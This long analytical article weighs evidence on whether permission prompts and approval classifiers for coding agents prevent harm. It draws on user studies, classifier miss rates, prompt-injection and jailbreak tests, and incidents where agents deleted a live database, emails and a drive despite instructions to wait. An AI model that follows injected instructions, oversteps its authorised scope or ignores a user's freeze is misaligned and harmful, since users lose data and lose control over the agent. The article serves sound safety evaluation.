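Fewer interruptions can also change what people attempt. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck that he had started an agent at 10 p.m. and in the morning found three pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews. He runs three or four sessions in parallel. Before auto mode existed, he had begun building his own substitute, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. Engineers at Nuro hated the prompts,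 but the company considered bypass mode too dangerous to allow, so their only realistic alternative to auto mode was to approve actions constantly. Anthropic chose these customers for an article promoting the product, so their results are possible but may not be typical.

Anthropic's broadest claim is that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests), which it offers as a sign that less overhead means more output. But these users had chosen auto mode while it was still optional, and people who rely heavily on agents had the most to gain from it. If heavy users produced 50% more pull requests than others in any mode, and made up 90% of auto mode users but only 30% of everyone else, auto mode users would average 26% more pull requests even if the mode had no effect. The post is also unclear about whether Anthropic compared these users with their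 colleagues or with their own earlier output.

A count of pull requests also leaves out their size and quality, and whether anyone accepted them. If an agent produces three overnight, a colleague has three to review in the morning, so review may take up part of the time saved on prompts.

Even if the whole 25% were real, it would apply to people who give up permission prompts for auto mode, not to those already in bypass mode, who have no prompts to lose. For them, the only drawbacks of moving to auto mode are a short wait before each checked command, some extra computing on plans that charge for it, and an occasional wrong block. These drawbacks are small by Anthropic's own figures, so a programmer in bypass mode who expects even a modest benefit from the classifier has a reason to switch.

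## Experiments with people: how much a permission prompt protects

Permission prompts take time, but removing them adds risk only if they would have stopped something harmful. Usage records can't show whether they would have, but researchers can test this by planting a harmful action among the prompts and counting how many people refuse it.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

For its August 2026 post on the change of default, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

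The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's approval classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reported that the classifier alone stopped 800 commands and the testers alone stopped six. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
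| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. They refused only six, probably because some commands were hard for both to recognize as harmful.

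Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but it can't be the main reason for the low average, because testers who had seen few prompts still let through about 83% of the dangerous commands. Reducing the number of prompts might therefore help less than the decline suggests. The 5% is also close to what someone would block by clicking without paying attention. Claude Code users refuse 3% of all permission prompts, and someone who refused 3% at random would block 3% of the dangerous commands.

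Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 89% rests on few separate judgements by the classifier. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it chose when to make the swap. If faster testers had clicked through more prompts by then, the decline may partly reflect differences between faster and slower testers. The testers' programming experience isn't reported, so some may have read the command without understanding it. Anthropic also doesn't say how often testers refused harmless commands, and a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%.

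One objection is that Anthropic had a product decision to justify. Another is that the testers' own work was not at risk, and programmers whose work is at risk might read more carefully. Laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same weakness. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the 97% approval rate in ordinary use is little evidence of closer reading. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch about 41%, less than half the share the classifier caught.

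The classifier's figure may not hold for subtler dangers, and the classifier has missed harmful actions in other tests. Before the results came out, Willison asked Anthropic staff how they used Claude Code safely. One of them, Cat Wu, replied that for the main categories of risk, "the risks are far lower than the average human reviewer". If the average reviewer misses 86% of clearly dangerous commands, a system can easily do better and still be unsafe.

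### Overreach described in plain language

People did much better in an independently funded experiment (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). In it, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. No real accounts or money were involved.

The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks it was given, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport, adding $12 of travel insurance, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading bank transactions, posting publicly about the trip, buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages. The prompts described each action in plain language.

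Yan compared three ways of handling permission. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model had sorted the actions beforehand into those that could run automatically and those that needed the user's approval. The third group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and access to private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

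| Permission design | People | Average prompts | Overreach blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review, with prompts for some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules written by the user | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The first group allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, so it was not refusing indiscriminately. It spent about eight seconds on each decision, close to the six seconds assumed in the earlier example of a programmer answering prompts.

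The 53.9% also measures people's judgment, because the model sent all seven overreach actions to the user. The small gap between the first two groups could easily be due to chance. Automated review reduced the number of prompts by eight per person and did not itself approve any overreach, though Yan tested it on only 18 fixed actions.

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. These 35 people faced 245 overreach actions in total. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to a prompt, and people approved 133 of those (67%). People in the group that decided on every action approved 40%.

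Yan could not determine why the approval rate was higher. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk. After adjustment, the rules group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the first group (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The difference from the automated-review group was 14.5 points, but was not statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan had assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, so the full comparison was not fully randomised. But in the original randomised sample, the gap with the first group was 25 points.

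Some approvals contradicted the answers participants had given about similar actions before the simulated day began. In 56 cases, participants who had answered "never" were later prompted about the matching action because their rule was "ask", and they approved it in 24 of them. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control was a poor guide to how much overreach they stopped.

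Some of Salerno and colleagues' respondents wanted an agent to ask permission each time, but Yan's results suggest that asking provides little protection unless people are willing to refuse. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two of the overreach actions and none of the necessary ones, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

### Why people caught 13.6% in one study and 59.6% in the other

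The wording of the prompts is one likely reason. Most people can understand "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", but a user may have little idea what a shell command will do, as in some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied.

Bad actions were also much rarer in Anthropic's experiment. Each tester saw one dangerous command, sometimes after 50 or more other prompts. In Yan's first group, seven of the 18 prompts concerned overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Real programming work is much closer to Anthropic's set-up, though dangerous commands are probably even rarer there.

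The participants also had different tasks. Yan asked people to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant", so judging the assistant was the whole task. Anthropic's testers were in a coding study, and the prompts interrupted their work. Neither group risked real losses, but people may find it easier to imagine an assistant reading their private messages than to care about files in a test environment.

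The type of action probably had the opposite effect. A user has no reason to want a clearly dangerous command, but may want travel insurance. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport, although nobody had requested it. Excluding that action raises the group's refusal rate from 59.6% to about 68%. If both studies had used only actions that nobody would want, the gap between them might have been even larger.

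For these reasons, 59.6% is not a good estimate of how often programmers would catch a dangerous shell command. The result is still some evidence that people can provide real protection when they get a few understandable questions and time to consider them.

### What a prompt shows, and when it appears

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of a permission prompt's content in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the filename looks ordinary, so a prompt about the final step gives the user no reason to refuse.

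The researchers had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about harmful requests. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
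| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version showed that the file came from the full invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user had to compare this with the original instruction. Approvals of harmful requests fell by more than half between the first and last versions, while approvals of harmless requests fell by about six percentage points.

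Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, which only reorganised the facts, brought an adjusted improvement of 7.9 percentage points. This may be chance, since the 95% credible interval ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. The consequence statement also didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps. People approved seven of 30 such harmful requests with either of the last two versions.

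The prompt that worked best took twice as long to answer as the short one, and programmers who got such a prompt every few minutes might soon stop reading the extra information. The experiment had only 20 volunteers per version, all unpaid, and harmful requests were far more common than in ordinary work. The statements in the prompts were also always correct. In a real product, the system that writes them could make mistakes, and users might trust a reassuring but false statement.

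People may fail to notice a danger even when an alert interrupts them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. One group saw a single warning at the start, another saw a reminder beside every reply, and a third got an alert that stopped their work when the agent produced something suspicious. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable.

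Only 8.6% of people noticed a problem after the single warning, compared with 20.0% with the constant reminder and 25.0% with the alert. These figures include people who were merely unsure, and noticing a problem doesn't necessarily mean stopping it. The paper also gives inconsistent group sizes, about 100 people for each warning in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. If the second set is right, the difference between the reminder and the alert is three people.

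The alert helped most when the output was easy to check. In a web search task, the share who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% with the single warning to 50% with the alert. In a travel task that required more checking, the share rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Technical professionals did no better than other participants. Some people who missed the attack said the alerts had made them feel safer, so a warning can increase trust in the agent.

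A clearer display can also increase misplaced confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. In the first, people and the agent together got a price comparison for an aquarium's annual passes wrong in ten of 12 attempts. The researchers later designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest gain.

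Well-timed checks can save users time. In a 30-step task, an error at step 5 may spoil the next 25 steps if the user checks only at the end. A check at step 10 would leave only a few steps to redo, while a check after every step would interrupt the user 30 times. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that chooses intermediate checks to minimise the total time spent checking, finding errors, correcting them and redoing work. Among 48 participants, these checks reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred them.

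Zhou and colleagues measured time and ordinary errors, so their result doesn't show that fewer checks are safe when one action could delete a database. A check on an irreversible action has to come before the action, wherever that action falls in the task. A product could prompt the user before each such action and leave the rest for occasional review.

### How much risk removal adds

The earlier formula used a guess of one half for q, the share of harmful actions that a check catches. The measured catch rates can replace that guess. The example assumed a 10% yearly chance of a harmful attempt and a 1,000-hour repair, so the expected loss without any check is 100 hours a year. A check reduces this to 100 × (1 − q) hours, and removing it multiplies the remaining loss by 1 / (1 − q).

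| Check | Share caught | Expected loss with the check | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts after 50 or more earlier ones | 5% | 95 hours | 1.05 times the loss |
| Prompts, average of Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 86 hours | 1.16 times the loss |
| Prompts as effective as in Yan's first group | 59.6% | 40 hours | 2.5 times the loss |
| Approval classifier in Anthropic's test | 89% | 11 hours | 9 times the loss |

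The invented example affects the hours but not the multipliers in the last column. A programmer who has stopped reading prompts loses little protection by turning them off, whereas switching from the classifier to bypass mode could increase the expected loss ninefold. Removing the prompts could more than double the expected loss for someone who reads them carefully. These comparisons leave out any extra risk from letting the agent run for longer without prompts.

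The programmer in this example spends 20 hours a year on prompts. Even if the programmer would bear the whole loss from harmful actions, the prompts are worth keeping only if they catch at least 20% of those actions, and Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share. Someone who approves each prompt in a second, without reading it, spends only 3.3 hours a year on them and would save five hours of expected loss at a 5% catch rate. Unread prompts can therefore be worth keeping, but not if the interruptions waste more than another 1.7 hours a year.

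Anthropic's figures suggest that, for a programmer who already uses the classifier, adding a prompt for every action would reduce expected loss by only about 34 minutes a year. This is a strong argument against using both for routine work, though the estimate relies on the six cases that only the testers caught.

More informative prompts are worth using only if they are infrequent. The best version in Hossain and colleagues' experiment caught 75.8% of harmful requests and took about 33 seconds to answer. In the worked example, catching that share would save 76 hours a year, but answering 50 such prompts a day would take 111 hours, while answering ten a day would take 22 hours. The catch rate would probably be lower in real work, where few requests are harmful, but people would also tire less with ten prompts than with 50.

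In the post that made auto mode the default, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). The post's experiment did not test that kind of review, in which a programmer expects danger and knows what could break.

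## Tests of AI systems with guardrails on and off

The experiments with people couldn't measure how often an agent would attempt a harmful action, because researchers planted those actions. Running a system on the same tasks with the guardrail on and off shows how much harm the guardrail prevents.

### Prompt injection

Anthropic commissioned a test of this kind from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, for its August 2026 post. The test used 72 scenarios containing hidden instructions for an agent to do something irreversible, such as leak private data or commit financial fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times on the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were current on 17 July, and withheld the scenarios from Anthropic.

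| Model | Attacks that succeeded without approval checks | Attacks that succeeded with automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |

Switching GPT-5.6 Sol from Auto-review to Full Access more than tripled the number of successful attacks, from 42 to 137 out of 720. For Claude, switching from auto mode to bypass mode made little difference. If the 0.09% success rate in bypass mode covers the same three models that Trajectory Labs tested in auto mode (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode had none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

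The figures mostly reflect how well the Claude models resisted these attacks without the classifier, although Anthropic presents the result as an illustration of how well layered defences work. Even in bypass mode, the Claude models resisted more of the attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol did with its reviewer on. The risk added by removing a guardrail therefore depends heavily on the underlying model. For every 1,000 attacks like these, removing the guardrail would let about 132 more succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol and about one more against the Claude models.

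Anthropic paid for the test and published the results, and its product did better. The attacks don't seem to have favoured Claude, since Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7. However, Full Access in Codex removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection for both products, so the test didn't cover any safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

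A score of zero in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent tests. With no success in 72 scenarios, attacks could still succeed in up to about 4% of such scenarios. Real attackers can also adapt to a particular defence. Willison, who worries more about prompt injection than about agents' accidents, wrote that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved prompt injection for Claude. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a later demonstration by Rehberger, a security researcher, whose attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in 60% to 80% of a few runs.

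Other attacks have succeeded much more often across several products. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a test in which Singh, Yang and Chen gave coding agents malicious requests written as GitHub issues, which are a project's bug reports and tasks. Across Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code, 66.5% of the requests got past every guardrail, and the figure for Codex Desktop alone was 79.2%. None of the rejections came from protections in the agent software, so they came from the models' own refusals.

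### How often the approval classifier misses

A more direct way to test an approval classifier is to give it actions known to be dangerous and count how many it allows. Anthropic published two such tests when it released auto mode in March 2026. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested the classifier on Anthropic's behalf with artificial attacks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it independently with AmPermBench, a set of ambiguous requests.

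All of these actions would run in bypass mode. If the classifier misses a share m of them, switching it off multiplies the number that run by 1/m.

| Dangerous actions tested | Number | Missed | Effect of switching the classifier off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overreach by Anthropic's agents | 52 | 17% | About 6 times as many run |
| Artificial data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | About 18 times |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | Not published | 7% | About 14 times |
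| Unsafe actions in AmPermBench | 142 | 81% | About 1.2 times |

The first row is the most realistic but the least precise. Its 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

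In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not give permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

Some of the misses result from reducing interruptions. The quick first pass alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions and 1.8% of the data leaks. The second pass clears most of the harmless actions flagged by mistake, but it also roughly tripled the misses. Anthropic had therefore already traded some protection for performance when it designed the guardrail, before any user changed a setting. It judged the guardrail a substantial improvement for people in bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for anyone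 who carefully reviews every action.

Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The 7% includes attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic, which could have made the improvement look larger. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. At those rates, a 12% miss rate would have fallen to nearly 8%.

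Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Ordinary overreach, such as deleting one branch too many, may be harder to catch than a command that sends passwords to a stranger, because it looks much like the task the user asked for.

### Ambiguous requests

AmPermBench focuses on such cases, with 128 requests covering four routine jobs: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. Ji and colleagues varied how precisely a request was worded, how many items it covered and whether it concerned test or live systems. Each request had a fixed list of items the agent was allowed to touch.

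Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 changes in auto mode. Of these, 142 affected something it was not allowed to touch, and 115 of those 142 went through, a miss rate of 81% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%).

Of the 115 misses, 51 happened because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check. The test environments kept their records of jobs and stored files there, and the agent often edited those records directly when it couldn't find the usual command. Editing a file would not necessarily cancel a job on a real cluster, but some companies do control their systems through files in a project folder.

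Even among the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%). More precise requests did not clearly help. When requests concerned live systems instead of test systems, the overall miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but the share of safe actions blocked rose from 9% to 35%. If this pattern holds in practice, users will have more safe actions blocked on live systems, and so more reason to switch the classifier off where a mistake would do the most damage.

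Ji and colleagues also ran the same model on the same requests in bypass mode.

| Job | Tasks completed safely in bypass mode | Tasks completed safely in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting branches | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Cancelling jobs | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Restarting services | 43.8% | 59.4% |
| Deleting stored files | 21.9% | 18.8% |
| All jobs | 29.7% | 32.8% |

The overall improvement is four tasks out of 128, which could be chance because each request was run only once. However, the five extra tasks in restarting services are consistent with the classifier's record of blocking unauthorised restarts of live systems. Switching auto mode off would have made little difference to the outcome of these requests.

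The 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, as Ji and colleagues stress, because they deliberately gave permitted and forbidden items very similar names. Their tasks were artificial, and they tested only one model. Another Claude model, Opus, judged which actions were unsafe, though a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. Anthropic does not seem to have published a reply. It has since moved the classifier to a newer model and given it more information about the repository, so the April miss rate may be out of date.

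According to *Ajar* (2026), a study of several defences for agents, Anthropic has not released the source code for auto mode, so outside researchers can test its classifier only inside Claude Code. They cannot see how the classifier handles an action unless the agent proposes it.

### Harm hidden inside a command

The text of a command may not reveal its effects. If a user asks for a clean rebuild of a project, the agent may propose `make clean && make`. Depending on the project's build file, this command could delete only temporary files or it could delete the source code. An approval classifier that receives only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

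Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, used two sets of tasks to measure how much harm results from this. SABER, which other researchers wrote, has 682 tasks in which ordinary development work could lead to a specific harm, such as a leaked password or deleted data. YoloFS-Ext, which Wu and colleagues built, has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file.

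One paper compared auto mode both with having no approval step and with the paper's own system, Caper. Caper first runs each command in a sealed container and gives a second model a report of what changed. If that model rejects the changes, Caper restores the container to its earlier state.

| Approval | SABER tasks that ended in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% |
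| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% |

By these figures, switching auto mode off would increase harm on SABER by about a third. On YoloFS-Ext the gap is nine tasks out of 102, which could be due to chance. But the runs without approval did not use Claude Code, so the classifier may not be the only reason for the difference. Wu and colleagues used Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as auto mode's classifier, so the results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product with Anthropic's own models.

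The comparison between auto mode and Caper is better controlled, because both ran inside Claude Code with the same agent and approving model. Caper did much better than auto mode on YoloFS-Ext, partly because Wu and colleagues designed that test around the kind of hidden harm that Caper can detect. On SABER, Caper reduced harm by about a third compared with auto mode.

Caper achieved its advantage without blocking more harmless commands. Each dangerous task in YoloFS-Ext has a harmless twin with the same request and command. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of these twins, and Caper inside Claude Code blocked it in 2.0%. When Caper ran outside Claude Code, the median approval took 3.2 seconds, so an agent would wait more than five minutes over 100 commands. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the container, so it has to run commands with the network closed or tightly controlled.

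The choice of model again mattered more than the choice between auto mode and no approval. With no approval, DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm on 52.7% of the SABER tasks and GLM-5.3-Flash on 19.7%. That 33-percentage-point gap is more than six times the difference between auto mode and no approval.

Some guardrails may be worse than none. With the same agent and surrounding software, 94.1% of the YoloFS-Ext tasks ended in harm when a guardrail model called TS-Guard was used, compared with 71.6% without approval. Each system ran each task only once, but a gap of 23 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

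### How often agents break rules when nothing stops them

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measures how often agents go beyond a harmless request that they could have completed without overstepping. This comes closer to showing how often agents would get into dangerous situations during ordinary work than tests built around those situations, which can't show it. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the study covered 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which ran with few restrictions, overstepped substantially more often than OpenHands, which asks before continuing. These are different products, so their approval settings may not explain the whole difference.

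When the researchers removed the sentence in the task that stated what the agent was authorised to do, Claude Code's rate of overreach rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. Programmers probably leave such a sentence out of many everyday requests, so a benchmark that always includes it would make removing a guardrail look safer than it is.

Coding agents overstepped less often in a small test reported in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), crossing one of the tested boundaries in 4 of 60 runs when they had neutral instructions and nothing to block them. The test had 15 runs per condition. At that rate, 15 runs without a guardrail would contain one violation on average, so a comparison of this size may show no difference even if the guardrail works perfectly. The paper draws no conclusion about whether the protections worked.

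Agents that have to follow a company's rules break them much more often. In the study described earlier of checks written in ordinary code, Hong and colleagues also counted the tasks in which the agent broke at least one rule that the code could have enforced. The agent's instructions included the full set of rules each time.

| Tasks | Model | Broke a rule without the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Airline service | GPT-4o | 52% |
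| Airline service | GPT-5 | 20% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% |
| Medical records, two general tools | GPT-5 | 39% |
| Medical records, eight specific tools | GPT-5 | 23% |
| Medical records, user tries to provoke a violation, general tools | GPT-5 | 78% |
| The same, specific tools | GPT-5 | 62% |

With the checks on, every figure in the last column falls to zero, because the checks reject any action that breaks one of the rules being counted. The zeros don't cover rules that code can't enforce. The in-car benchmark has a broader score for following its whole policy, which relies partly on a model's judgement. With the checks on, that score rose from 83% to 97%, so some violations probably remained.

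The violation rates without the checks may be somewhat too high, because Hong and colleagues counted a violation whenever the agent could not supply the information needed to check an action, such as which customer it was acting for. Breaking a rule also doesn't always cause harm. Even so, a company that removed these checks and relied on GPT-5 to follow its instructions should expect violations in roughly a fifth of ordinary tasks and in most tasks where the user tries to cause one.

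A better model reduced the violation rate from 52% with GPT-4o to 20% with GPT-5. Replacing two general tools with eight specific ones also lowered the rate on ordinary medical tasks, from 39% to 23%, without any check on what the agent did. A deployer can therefore reduce the risk of running without a guardrail by giving the agent less freedom.

### Classifiers against misuse

Content classifiers against misuse have to stop people who want the harmful result and may try many times to get it. When Anthropic announced its first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, it reported a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded against a Claude model from 86% to 4.4%, so removing them would have let through about 20 times as many attempts.

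This effect is larger than in most of the tests on agents, but the developer ran the test itself, on a model that is now old. The attempts were also produced in bulk, and a person who studies one classifier for weeks may succeed more often. Few users can switch these classifiers off.

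## Harm in real use: production records and incident reports

Researchers choose test tasks because something could go wrong in them, while records of real work show what happens with the tasks people actually give their agents. Anthropic has published one comparison based on such records, but it covers a small and unusual part of Claude Code's use and leaves out bypass mode. The main evidence on cases where a guardrail was off is reports of individual incidents.

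### Serious harm in flagged sessions

For its August 2026 post, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was, and again from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 for severity, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The second score let Anthropic exclude harm the user had requested.

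Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Anthropic found a lower rate in auto mode at every severity level it tested.

Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in all sessions. That also depends on how often the safety systems flag each kind of session. If they flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in about 6.3 of the manual sessions and 7.2 of the auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. The ranking reverses whenever the systems flag auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic's post doesn't give the flagging rates or explain what triggers a flag. If a block by the classifier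 can trigger a flag, the flagged auto mode sessions would include many in which the classifier had already prevented the harm, which would lower the 2.4%.

The sessions probably differed in other ways too. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, so users had chosen it, perhaps for particular kinds of work. If they also let it run longer, each session had more chances to go wrong, which would bias the comparison against auto mode. Broad allow-rules stay active in Manual mode, so "manual approval" may include commands that nobody approved at the time. Some of the gap could therefore come from these rules rather than from prompts that people approved without reading.

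The post also omits the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a margin of error, and it doesn't report whether people checked the model's scores. A model reading a session can detect that the agent deleted a table but may not be able to determine whether the company had a backup.

The gap is much smaller than in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who let through 86% of the dangerous commands, almost eight times the classifier's 11%. In the flagged sessions the ratio was 2.6. Real harmful actions may be harder for the classifier to recognise than the planted ones, or users may read more carefully when their own work is at risk. The difference could also come from how the sessions were selected.

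Anthropic published no figure for bypass mode, so its data don't directly show the effect of switching the guardrail off. A rough estimate is possible if bypass users do similar work and each harmful session contains only one harmful action. If approval prompts stop 13.6% of such actions, as they did in the experiment, about 7.3% of comparable bypass sessions would contain serious harm. If real users stop half, the share would be 12.6%. Both figures are well above the 2.4% for auto mode, but 7.3% is only slightly worse than manual approval. Anthropic presumably has the records to measure the rate directly.

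### Instructions that nothing enforced

In two well-known incidents, the user had told the agent to wait and assumed that this was enough. The first happened in July 2025 on Replit, a service where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live database, which held about 1,200 records of executives and a similar number of company profiles.

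Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the warning eleven times in capital letters. He had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes first, according to SFist (2025). These instructions were only messages to a model, and SaaStr writes that enforcing a real freeze on Replit was "simply impossible". Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* confirms that Replit used the same database for testing and live data, which Lemkin hadn't known. When the agent's queries returned nothing, it ran destructive commands on the live records.

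Nobody had switched off a guardrail in this incident. The missing protection was a separate database for testing. Replit announced one within days, along with a planning mode in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any. SaaStr thinks the separate database would have prevented the deletion. This is convincing because an agent that can't reach the live data can't delete it, however it interprets its instructions. SaaStr was less impressed by the planning mode, which didn't enforce a freeze once work resumed.

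Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran into the same weakness in February 2026 while using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. On her real inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and, as Krebs on Security (2026) quotes her, "had to RUN to my Mac mini".

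LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened during "compaction", when an agent condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limits. The condensed version may have left out her instruction. If so, the agent's weeks of good behaviour on the smaller inbox were weak evidence of how it would handle the larger one, because the smaller inbox may never have required compaction.

Yue had asked for approvals, so she wasn't trying to save time by skipping them. Yan concludes that a plain-language instruction is not necessarily enforced, and that it may be too late to stop an agent once it has started. An approval prompt built into the software would probably have worked in this case, because Yue expected to review each suggestion before anything happened. Giving the agent permission to read mail but not delete it would have worked even if she had stopped paying attention.

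### Agents running without prompts

In late November 2025, Google's agentic coding tool Antigravity deleted the contents of a user's entire drive. Of the incidents described here, this one comes closest to the usual picture of a user who turns off the guardrails and regrets it. The user, a photographer in Greece who gave his name as Tassos M, was making a program to sort his pictures by rating. Based partly on correspondence with him, The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that he was using "Turbo mode", which lets the agent execute commands without asking. The command was meant to clear the project's temporary files, but it targeted the whole drive and skipped the Recycle Bin.

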